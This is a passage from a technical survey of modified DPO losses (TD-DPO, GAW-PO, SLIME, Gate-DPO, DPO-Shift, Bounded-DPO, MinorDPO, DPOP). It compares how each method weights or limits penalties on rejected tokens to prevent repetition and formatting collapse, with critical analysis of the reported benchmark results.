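A mask requires the developer to know in advance which tokens matter. TD-DPO, the method that Lai and colleagues developed for the therapy dialogues, identifies them by comparing the chosen and rejected replies. It finds the longest stretch of text common to both, then repeats the search in the text on either side. It labels matching tokens as shared and the rest as edited. In the rejected reply, edited tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens get 0.5. All tokens in the chosen reply keep a weight of 1.

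In the Oslo pair, TD-DPO would double the penalty on the wrong digit and halve it on the zeros, the brace and the EOS token. The shared opening would no longer cancel out. Its net weight would be $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so training would raise its probability.

TD-DPO nearly eliminated the damage that Lai and colleagues had measured under plain DPO. On the 182 test prompts, its replies averaged 7.75 tokens, and one reply reached 30 tokens, compared with 19 replies under DPO. Repetition was 0.33%, below the SFT model's 0.98%. On the real dialogues, replies averaged 10.31 tokens, almost the same as the SFT model's 10.25, though repetition was slightly higher, at 0.94% instead of 0.58%. The EOS probabilities after the reference replies also returned almost to the SFT model's levels.

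TD-DPO probably penalised the rejected reply more in total than DPO did. If about 37% of the reply's tokens were shared, which was the average similarity of the pairs, the mean weight of its tokens was $0.37 \times 0.5 + 0.63 \times 2 \approx 1.4$. The repetition under DPO therefore seems to have depended more on which tokens were penalised than on the total penalty. This is consistent with measurements of the trained models, in which DPO and TD-DPO had changed the edited words of the reference replies by almost the same amount, but DPO had changed the shared words more.

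The reference replies still became less likely under TD-DPO. Their negative log-likelihood rose from 2.25 to 2.51, a little over half the increase under DPO. A model can evidently assign somewhat less probability to good answers without starting to repeat itself.

Lai and colleagues also tried other ways of distributing the weights. The last column gives the share of test replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of unwanted agreement.

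| Variant | Shared tokens, chosen | Shared tokens, rejected | Repetition, test prompts | Repetition, real dialogues | Free of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 4.13% | 4.34% | 86.81% |
| Weights on the chosen reply only | 0.5 | 1 | 5.28% | 2.94% | 80.77% |
| Weights on both replies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41% | 1.87% | 90.11% |
| Shared tokens masked | 0 | 0 | 0.45% | 1.21% | 87.91% |
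| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.94% | 92.31% |

The masked variant, which removes shared tokens from the loss, is the most informative comparison. It cut repetition by about 90% on the test prompts and almost 75% on the real dialogues. This is good evidence that including shared tokens in the loss causes much of the repetition, but it isn't conclusive, because the masked run probably kept TD-DPO's double penalty on edited words.

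Among the three variants that halve some of the weights, weighting only the chosen reply gives a shared opening a net weight of −0.5, weighting both replies gives it 0, and TD-DPO gives it +0.5. In both sets of dialogues, repetition falls as this net weight rises. But plain DPO and the masked variant both give the opening a net weight of 0, and their results differ widely, so the shared tokens after the point where the replies first differ must matter too.

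Masking the shared tokens left 160 of the 182 replies free of the fault, compared with 168 for TD-DPO. When Lai and colleagues changed only the weights on the rejected reply in a separate sweep, the score also dropped as the weight on shared tokens approached zero. They explain that shared tokens act as anchors that keep the model from drifting.

That explanation may be right for the masked variant, which removes the upward push on the shared text. It fits the sweep less well, because the chosen reply's shared tokens kept their full weight there. Another possible reason is that when shared tokens count only in the chosen reply, the model can increase the margin by making those tokens more probable, without learning to tell the two replies apart. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the differences are small. The best weights also appear to have been chosen on the same 182 prompts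 used for the final test, which would slightly inflate TD-DPO's results.

The benefit didn't extend to the multiple-choice task. TD-DPO's parse rate there was 95.77%, about two answers below DPO's.

### Weights from gradients

Matching the text of the chosen and rejected responses can't show whether a shared token is correct in context. For example, the three backticks that open a code fence may be correct in one answer but are an error if the prompt asked for bare JSON. Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, therefore compares gradients instead of words. If raising the probability of a rejected token would also make the chosen response more probable, penalising that token would make the chosen response less probable, so GAW-PO reduces the penalty.

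The method computes the gradient $g_t$ of each rejected token's log-probability. It takes the dot product of $g_t$ with the gradient $G$ of the chosen response in the same pair, and with $\bar{G}$, the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$, and a logistic function turns the scores into weights:

$$s_t = \max\big(g_t \cdot G,\; g_t \cdot \bar{G}\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

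If three tokens of a rejected response have scores of 4, 0 and −2, dividing by the largest gives 1, 0 and −0.5, and the weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. The divided scores always lie between −1 and 1, so every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore reduces every penalty without removing any. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

Punctuation that the model is almost certain of, such as a closing brace, would hardly count in an ordinary sum of gradients over the chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues divide each chosen token's gradient by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so that high-probability tokens influence the comparison about as much as low-probability ones.

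Computing a separate gradient for every token over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model would take too much compute, so the method measures gradients on a small set of added parameters, built from the main components of the model's weight matrices. It does this once, before training, and keeps the token weights fixed while the model changes. This took 63 hours of GPU time for about 209,000 pairs, compared with about 40 for a training run.

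In the published examples, the method gives the same token different weights depending on context. When a prompt asked for a JSON array and no other text, the method gave a high weight to the opening code fence in the rejected answer and low weights to the JSON punctuation and the correctly copied drug names. It gave the same code fence token a low weight in an answer to another prompt that didn't forbid a fence.

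The closing fence in the first answer also got a lower weight than the opening one. This is sensible because closing an open fence is correct, and penalising the second fence as hard as the first could teach the model to leave fences open. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that the first tokens of a faulty passage should be penalised, but that penalising later tokens as strongly may do harm because they often just continue coherently from the error.

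Dutulescu and colleagues tested the trained models on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. With $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, DPO 41.02 and the SFT model 39.86. This comparison isn't quite fair, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO used $2 \times 10^{-6}$. When both used $10^{-5}$, their scores were similar at high values of $\beta$.

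The methods' results diverged at low values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from its starting point. DPO scored best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82. To test whether the difference came from the choice of tokens or just from a weaker penalty, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two more models at $\beta = 0.002$. One used the average weight, 0.489, for every rejected token, and the other used random weights between 0 and 1.

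| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 | 76.63 |
| 0.489 for all | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 | 76.71 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 | 76.61 |

Most of the rescue came from the weaker penalty, since even random weights prevented the collapse. With a uniform weight $w$ on the rejected response, the direction of each update is

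$$\nabla_w - w\,\nabla_l = w\,(\nabla_w - \nabla_l) + (1 - w)\,\nabla_w$$

where $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ are again the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The first part is ordinary DPO at reduced strength, and the second is supervised training on the chosen response. At $w = 0.489$ the two parts are about equal. Halving the penalty on one side is therefore a hidden way of adding supervised training, and the same holds for the shared tokens in TD-DPO.

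The choice of tokens mattered most for programming. On HumanEval+, the SFT model scored 68.84. The models with uniform and random weights scored lower, and the model with gradient weights scored higher. This fits the idea that GAW-PO protects structural tokens, since programs depend on exact punctuation. But a program can fail its tests because of a missing bracket or a logical error, and these scores don't separate the two. All the results also come from one model and one preference dataset.

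### Looping answers as the rejected side

When an answer is rejected because its text is malformed, the penalty falls largely on the tokens that should be penalised. Kutalev and Markoff used DPO in this way against repetition. They searched their archive for prompts on which their models had produced loops, generated clean answers to the same prompts, and paired each clean answer with the looping one as the rejected response.

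They distinguished cycles, in which text repeated until the model ran out of context, from repetitions. They counted a passage as a repetition if it was longer than 20 characters and appeared at least seven times, or longer than 100 characters and appeared at least twice in a row.

This gave about 40,000 pairs, which they filtered by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. They sampled answers from the SFT model, set the limit at the 95th percentile of those answers' perplexity, and kept only pairs in which both responses were below it. About 7,000 pairs remained for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for the 29-billion-parameter one. The filter is unlikely to have removed many loops, since repeated text usually has a low perplexity.

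| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

Both faults fell by more than half in both models, which agrees with Cardoso and colleagues' results on transcription. The larger model still repeated itself on almost 9% of the test prompts. These prompts tend to cause loops, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the faults occur in ordinary use.

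Another benefit of these pairs is that only the clean, chosen answer contains an EOS token, because the rejected one cycles until the context runs out. Training therefore raises the probability of EOS in the chosen response without penalising it in the rejected one. Masking the EOS token, as Meta did, would remove this benefit.

Kutalev and Markoff report no run that trained only on the clean answers, so those answers alone may account for part of the improvement. Lai and colleagues made that comparison for unwanted agreement. Further supervised training on the chosen replies raised the share of test replies without it from 58% to 68%, compared with 87% for DPO.

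## Keeping rejected tokens from vanishing

Masks and token weights set the size of the penalty on each rejected token, but they don't limit how far its probability can fall. Even with the penalty halved, a token's probability can drop from one in ten to one in a million if training lasts long enough. Several methods therefore make the penalty depend on how improbable the rejected text has become.

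SLIME, which Afanasyev and Iov proposed to fix formatting collapse, pushes a rejected token's probability back up once it is low enough. Most of the other methods only weaken or stop the downward push.

### SLIME's three terms

SLIME has no reference model. Like SimPO, it scores a response by its average log-probability per token, here written $\bar\ell_w$ for the chosen response and $\bar\ell_l$ for the rejected one. The gap between them is $m = \bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l$. With the published settings, the loss is the sum of three terms:

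$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -0.1\,\bar\ell_w$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{floor}} = \frac{0.1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t \in y_l} \text{softplus}(-\log p_t - 1.25)^{2.5}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\; 1.5 - m)\;\sigma\big(-2.5\,(m - 1)\big)$$

The anchor is supervised training on the chosen response at a tenth of the usual strength. This is one of several ways to raise that response's probability directly.

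The margin term teaches the preference by widening the gap between the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected tokens. It becomes exactly zero once the gap reaches 1.5 nats, where a typical chosen token is about 4.5 times as probable as a typical rejected one. DPO and SimPO have no such cutoff.

The middle term, the floor penalty, applies separately to each rejected token, whose probability is $p_t$. The function $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is well below zero and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The penalty is therefore small for likely tokens and grows quickly for unlikely ones. The constant 1.25, which the paper calls $\delta$, centres the transition at a probability of $e^{-1.25} \approx 0.29$.

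### Where the floor stops a falling token

The floor's upward pull on a token is the rate at which the penalty shrinks as the token's log-probability rises. Before averaging over the response, it is

$$0.25\;\text{softplus}(u)^{1.5}\,\sigma(u), \qquad u = -\log p_t - 1.25$$

where 0.25 is the exponent 2.5 times the weight 0.1. This gives:

| Probability of the rejected token | Upward pull of the floor |
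|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 |

The margin term pushes the same token down. When the two responses have equal averages, the strength of that push is 1.19, again before averaging, so it outweighs the floor until the token's probability has fallen to about 0.016. Below that, the floor is stronger. The balance point moves as the gap grows:

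| Gap $m$ | Downward push | Probability at which the floor balances it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Just under 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | None; the floor only raises |

These figures cover only the direct pushes on one token, not the effects of other positions through shared parameters. They also assume that the gap is a difference of per-token averages. Afanasyev and Iov use this form when they derive the gradients, but their main definition uses the log-probabilities of whole responses. Under that definition, the push on each token would not shrink with response length, but the floor's pull still would. For a rejected response of 200 tokens, the balance point would then lie about 98 nats down, too low to serve as a floor. Anyone implementing SLIME needs to check which version the code uses.

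A floor at 0.016 acts too late to protect a structural token. Suppose training pushes down a correct closing brace because it appears in a rejected object. When the brace's probability has fallen to 0.5, half the outputs already fail, and the floor's upward pull is only 0.03 against a downward push of 1.19. If the brace stays likely, it is because the chosen response pushes it up or the margin term switches off in time.

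The floor also protects real mistakes, such as a wrong digit or a stray code fence, because it responds only to a token's probability. One wrong token at 0.016 is a small risk, but an output with 60 structural positions and one such token at each would be correct only 38% of the time. Once the gap reaches 1.5, nothing opposes the floor and the mistake's probability rises. The downward push returns if the rejected response gains enough probability to bring the gap below 1.5. But the gap is an average over whole responses, so one mistake can regain a good deal of probability without bringing the push back.

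At a probability of 0.001 and a gap of zero, a rejected token gets a net upward push of about 2.2, more than the 1.29 that each chosen token gets (1.19 from the margin and 0.1 from the anchor). Rejected responses written by other models can contain tokens that are already this rare before training starts, and SLIME then trains the model to write them more often. This counteracts the squeezing effect, because the probability a rare token gains comes disproportionately from the most likely token. But whether raising a rare token is worthwhile depends on why it was rare.

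### The evidence for the floor

Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used a third of UltraFeedback for SFT and the rest for one pass of preference training at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. They trained small added matrices and the output layer instead of the full network. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, where answers are graded out of ten, and Arena-Hard, where answers are compared with those of a baseline model.

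| Method | Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 | 7.5 | 5.40 | 32.1 | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.30 | 39.0 | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 | 5.72 | 25.8 | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 | 5.93 | 39.8 | 6.15 | 13.1 |

SLIME has the best score in five of the six columns. It beats DPO on MT-Bench by 0.57 to 1.00 points on all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO scores higher on Llama, and the stated error ranges of the two methods overlap on all three models.

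SimPO's score of 0.7 on Gemma looks like a collapse, and the paper treats it as evidence that a loss based only on the margin makes a model unlearn good output. But the same model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.71 to 5.03, and a model that had lost its basic syntax should do badly on both benchmarks. SimPO may also have been poorly tuned, since the only setting reported for it is a $\gamma$ of 0.2, well below the usual range.

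Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on Gemma with one part removed at a time. Without the floor, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.74 and the Arena-Hard score from 13.1 to 12.1. The Arena-Hard drop is within the stated error, which for the full method is about one point either way in one table and up to 1.5 in another. Removing only the anchor lowered the scores more, to 5.21 on MT-Bench and 11.1 on Arena-Hard.

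They also varied the floor's exponent. In the table below, the second column is calculated from the formula at a gap of zero.

| Floor | Balances the push at a probability of | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Exponent 1.0 | Never | 5.70 | 12.2 |
| Exponent 1.5 | About $10^{-28}$ | 5.86 | 12.2 |
| Exponent 2.0 | 0.0007 | 5.76 | 11.2 |
| Exponent 2.5 | 0.016 | 6.15 | 13.1 |
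| Exponent 3.0 | 0.039 | 5.66 | 12.7 |

Only the exponent of 2.5 clearly beats having no floor on MT-Bench, and the next larger exponent scores slightly below it. There could be a narrow optimum, but a lucky run would produce the same pattern, and all the runs used one random seed. If 2.5 was chosen because it scored best on these benchmarks, the comparison also overstates its advantage.

The experiments didn't count malformed outputs. They also didn't track the probabilities of rejected tokens, so it is unknown whether any token came near the floor.

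### Weakening the penalty as the response becomes rare

Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi published in May 2026, never raises a rejected response directly. It multiplies the rejected term by a factor between 0 and 1, the gate, which shrinks when the response is already improbable:

$$\rho = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - \rho\, g_l)\big)$$

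As before, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since training began. The number $s$ summarises how probable the rejected response is now, $\tau$ is the value of $s$ at which the gate is half closed, and $\alpha = 50$ sets how sharply it closes. Training treats the gate $\rho$ as a constant within each step, so the model can't lower the loss by changing it.

There are two versions of $s$. The sequence version is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.10$. A rejected response with a mean of 0.20 keeps 99% of its penalty, one at 0.10 keeps half, and one at 0.05 keeps about 8%, with a minimum of 0.7%. The token version is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.005$. It keeps at least 43.8% of the penalty, however improbable the response becomes.

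Closing the gate also keeps the model learning from the chosen response. In DPO, a large fall in the rejected response's log-probability widens the margin, which shrinks the weight on both responses. If the rejected response has lost 26.35 nats and the chosen one has not changed, then at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's weight falls to 6.7% of $\beta$, whereas a gate of 0.1 leaves it at 43%. In the Pythia-410M run, the average weight on held-out pairs fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% under either gate.

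The probabilities changed as follows, in nats relative to the SFT model. Cal-DPO is a variant of DPO that pulls the two changes towards fixed targets, here +5 and −5 nats.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence version | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
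| Gate-DPO, token version | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

The gate turned a large loss for the chosen response into a small gain, but the margin was about 40% smaller. Part of the improvement could come from changing the model less, so IPO is a better comparison than DPO. IPO reached the same margin as the sequence version, but its chosen responses lost almost a nat and unrelated text lost over six nats more. Cal-DPO, which has no gate, came close to the gated results.

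In a separate sweep over $\tau$ with the same model and amount of training, the log-probability of chosen responses changed by −4.84 under DPO and +3.50 with the sequence gate. The directions matched the earlier result, but the sizes clearly depend on details of the run or the measurement. Chosen responses also became more probable under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In some of these, DPO alone lowered their log-probability only slightly, as with LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, where the drop was 0.06 nats. In that case, the token gate left the rejected response slightly more probable than before training (+0.08), because raising the probability of the chosen response can also raise that of a similar rejected one.

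The gate averaged about two thirds over the Pythia run, so its timing may not matter, and a constant weight of two thirds might work as well. GAW-PO's experiments with token weights make this plausible, since a uniform reduction accounted for most of the recovery there. Gate-DPO's published comparison includes a weight that follows a schedule over training, but a constant weight matched to the gate's average would be the more informative control.

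The evidence on output quality is limited. On 30 prompts, two judging models preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons. The judges picked the answer closer in meaning to a reference, and in one case they chose a text that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

The gate can miss a collapsed token in structured output because it computes a single number for the whole response, and most tokens in a JSON object have probabilities near 1. If one token out of 16 has fallen to a probability of 0.001 and the others are at 0.95, the geometric mean is still 0.62 and the gate is fully open. The token version also misses the collapsed token, since one token in 16 is less than a tenth of the response.

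### A constant reduction of the rejected term

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, made the simplest possible change, which is to multiply the rejected term by a number $f$ just under one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - f\, g_l)\big)$$

The number can stay constant or move linearly between a lower value and 1 during training. Even a small change matters. Suppose the log-probabilities of both responses fall by $k$ nats. DPO's margin doesn't change, so its loss does nothing to prevent this. With $f = 0.95$, the margin shrinks by $0.05k$, which raises the loss. With $f = 1.05$, the margin grows by $0.05k$, so the model can lower its loss by making every response in the dataset less probable. At this setting, a joint fall of 289 nats would produce the same margin of 14.45 as the DPO run on Pythia without separating the responses.

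Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$ on Llama 3-8B, which raised the penalty on rejected responses by only 5%, and the model soon produced unreadable responses. They don't report how many, but the run is unusually direct evidence that over-penalising rejected responses can destroy a model's output. It also puts ordinary DPO ($f = 1$) exactly on the boundary between losses that discourage a joint fall in the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses and losses that reward one.

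Held-out chosen responses from UltraFeedback were much more probable with $f = 0.95$ than after DPO. Their perplexity was 4.5 rather than 19.0, so a typical token had a probability of 0.22 rather than 0.05.

The theory behind the method compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same model. The chosen response's advantage under DPO-Shift is $1 - f$ times a quantity proportional to $\nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l$, the overlap described in the account of gradient entanglement. Lowering $f$ therefore helps the chosen response when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The corresponding quantity for the margin was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so lowering $f$ usually slows the separation of the two responses.

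MT-Bench scores reflect that cost:

| Weight on the rejected term | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |

Halving the rejected term clearly hurt both models. Of ten constant values tried between 0.5 and 0.95, three beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen. Perplexity was much better at 0.95, but the quality of chat answers did not visibly improve, so the chosen response's probability is a poor predictor of performance on this benchmark.

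In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on Pythia, DPO-Shift hardly helped. The chosen response's log-probability fell by 10.60 nats, compared with 11.90 under DPO. One possible reason is that a weight that approaches 1 during training would do little to limit the decline late in the run, when the rejected response has fallen furthest, though the two studies also used different models and data.

### Capping what the rejected response can contribute

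A different approach is to limit how much of the margin can come from the rejected side. Bounded-DPO, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, introduced, replaces the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

In terms of the changes $g_w$ and $g_l$, the loss becomes

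$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g_w - \log(\lambda e^{g_l} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives DPO, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the rejected response. At the recommended value of 0.5, the logarithm can't go below $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so a rejected response whose probability falls to zero adds only 0.69 nats to the margin. In the DPO run on Pythia, the rejected response's fall added 26.35 nats.

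The downward push fades as the rejected response loses probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it equals the pair's usual weight times $\sigma(g_l)$, which is one half at the start, 27% after the response has lost one nat, 12% after two and 0.7% after five. A loss of five nats spread over 200 tokens lowers each token's probability by just 2.5%, so Bounded-DPO switches off far sooner than the gate. Its push also depends on how far the response has fallen from its starting probability, whereas the gate and the floor depend on the current probability. A response that was rare from the beginning therefore still gets its initial push under Bounded-DPO.

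The cap leads to a guarantee for the chosen response. The loss starts at 0.69 nats with a margin of zero, and if it never rises above that, the margin can't become negative. Since the rejected side contributes at most $-\log(1-\lambda)$, the chosen response must satisfy

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\geq\; (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the response keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a single preference pair. In a real dataset, the average loss can go down while the loss on some pairs goes up, and the guarantee doesn't hold for those pairs. It also doesn't protect individual tokens. If the entire permitted drop in probability falls on a closing brace that started at 0.99, the brace's probability drops to 0.495 and the output fails about half the time.

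Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, proposed a sharper cut-off. Their loss, MinorDPO, counts the rejected response only while it is more probable than it was at the start:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MinorDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g_w - \max(0, g_l)]\big)$$

Once the rejected response falls below its original probability, lowering it further does not improve the training objective. The objective still trains the model on the chosen response and discourages raising the rejected one's probability along with it.

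Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback once with each of these losses and compared the resulting models on IFEval. The total is an average of four accuracy measures. The last column, calculated from the strict accuracy, is the number of prompts, out of 541, on which the model followed every instruction.

| Method | IFEval total | Prompts fully followed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.03 | 89 |
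| DPO | 25.25 | 101 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | 106 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 115 |

Bounded-DPO followed 14 more prompts than DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B it again followed 14 more (376 against 362), and the total rose from 72.73 to 74.28. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.45% to 29.95%. Each comparison rests on one run per method, so gains of this size could partly be chance, but Bounded-DPO did better than DPO on both models. These are also the only results for this group of methods on a benchmark closely related to format.

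In a deliberately harsh test, Cho and colleagues trained the small model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses and moved the model far from its reference. Bounded-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and kept the model close to the reference.

### Penalising the model's own most likely answer

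*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, June 2026) takes the opposite approach. It keeps DPO's pressure on the rejected response and adds pressure on a third response, the one the reference model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Sun calls the method DPOP, which is also the abbreviation for the older DPO-Positive.

The extra penalty applies only when the model still gives the rejected response a higher log-probability than the chosen one, and in the best version it grows in proportion to that difference. If $a$ is the average log-probability per token of the reference model's answer, the best-performing penalty on Llama is

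$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}} = -2\log\sigma(-a - 1)$$

Its push on $a$ has strength $2\sigma(a + 1)$. This is 1.3 at an average of −0.3 nats per token, which is typical of text a model is confident about, and 0.24 at −3 nats. The push therefore weakens as the answer becomes less probable, but it doesn't stop.

The penalty has some appeal as a remedy for squeezing because it takes some probability away from the most likely tokens, where DPO tends to concentrate it. With the penalty, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected score of 46.35 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.84 for DPO and 44.01 for SimPO. Gemma-2-9B scored 78.22, compared with 66.90 and 73.08. Sun ranked the penalty's settings by their score on this same benchmark, which probably inflates the advantage.

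For formatting, however, the penalty falls on the wrong tokens. In a model that already writes good JSON, the most likely token at a structural position is normally the correct one, and lowering its probability is the dangerous case in the worked example of a single softmax step. The EOS token at the end of the answer faces the same risk. The average answer was longer than under DPO (2,057 versus 1,909 on Llama and 1,970 versus 1,900 on Gemma), but without a measurement of endings, we can't tell whether the answers contained more content or the models stopped less reliably.

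The condition that switches the penalty on is also flawed, because it compares the log-probabilities of whole responses, which are usually lower for longer responses. When the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, the penalty can stay on even though the model has learned the preference. According to Sun, the main open question is how to tell a harmful default answer from an acceptable one that training should preserve.

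### What each limit costs

The table compares the methods that keep DPO's form on three outcomes from the worked example of the DPO loss, all with the same margin. It gives the loss of a single pair at $\beta = 0.1$, with the gate fixed at 0.1. The loss before training is 0.69, so a higher value means that the outcome is worse than the untrained model under that method's loss.

| Change in chosen / rejected (nats) | DPO | DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | Gate-DPO, gate at 0.1 | Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | MinorDPO |
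|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.00 / −12.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| −11.90 / −26.35 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| −100.00 / −114.45 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 8.86 | 9.93 | 10.00 |

DPO-Shift ranks the outcomes correctly but still scores the worst one as an improvement. The methods in the last three columns penalise any large drop in the chosen response's probability, but they add little to the score for making the rejected response less likely, even in the first row, where the chosen response became more likely.

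That credit matters when the rejected response contains a mistake that the model often makes. Suppose that it opens with a friendly sentence where the prompt asked for bare JSON, that the model writes the first word of that sentence with probability 0.40, and that it is nearly certain of the other 19 tokens. If the response's whole fall in probability is concentrated on one token, the direct downward push on that token ends, or becomes negligible, at these probabilities:

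| Method | Wrong opening word, starting at 0.40 | Correct closing brace, starting at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and DPO-Shift | No limit | No limit |
| Gate-DPO | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| SLIME, at a gap of zero | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Bounded-DPO, at 1% of the pair's weight | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| MinorDPO | 0.40 | 0.95 |

MinorDPO fully protects the brace but doesn't directly suppress the friendly opening, which loses probability only as training raises the correct first token in the chosen response. Bounded-DPO suppresses the opening to 0.004, which is enough for most purposes, but it would let the brace fall almost as far. SLIME holds both at the same level and is the only one of these losses that raises them again if they fall below it.

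A limit based on probability can't distinguish a correct brace from a common mistake, because their probabilities may fall at the same rate. For a known formatting fault, a team could combine one of these limits with a mask that removes correct punctuation from the rejected term but keeps the mistake. None of these studies tried that combination.

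## Protecting the chosen response

Limiting the penalty slows the fall in the probability of rejected tokens. Adding a loss term that keeps the chosen response probable helps keep the output well formed more directly. If the chosen response is a valid JSON object, this term raises the probability of its brackets, commas and EOS token in contexts where they are correct.

In the earlier example, the closing brace has a probability of 0.95 after the right population and 0.80 after the wrong one, and we assume that every push applies fully in both contexts. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO starts with a weight of 0.05 on each response. For each unit of learning rate, the chosen response pushes the brace's logit up by $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ and the rejected response pushes it down by $0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$. Supervised training on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2 adds an upward push of $0.2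 \times 0.05 = 0.01$, so the net push becomes 0.0025 upward. If the brace loses probability after the chosen text, the added push gets stronger.

This protection covers only the chosen text. For example, a model may open its answer with a code fence even though the prompt asked for bare JSON. No chosen response contains a fence, so the supervised term never trains the model to close one. If the rejected response contains an opening and a closing fence, the pair's only training signal for the closing fence comes from that response, where the loss lowers its probability. Loops present the same problem because clean chosen answers contain no example of how to leave one. Mouiche and Bahi's models still looped after training with a modified DPO that raised the probability of the chosen responses. In a comparison described with the limits on training pressure, three of the methods below failed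 to stop probability from concentrating on one token.

The added term also teaches the model any fault in the chosen response, so the pairs need checking first.

### The NLL term

The simplest addition is the ordinary supervised loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

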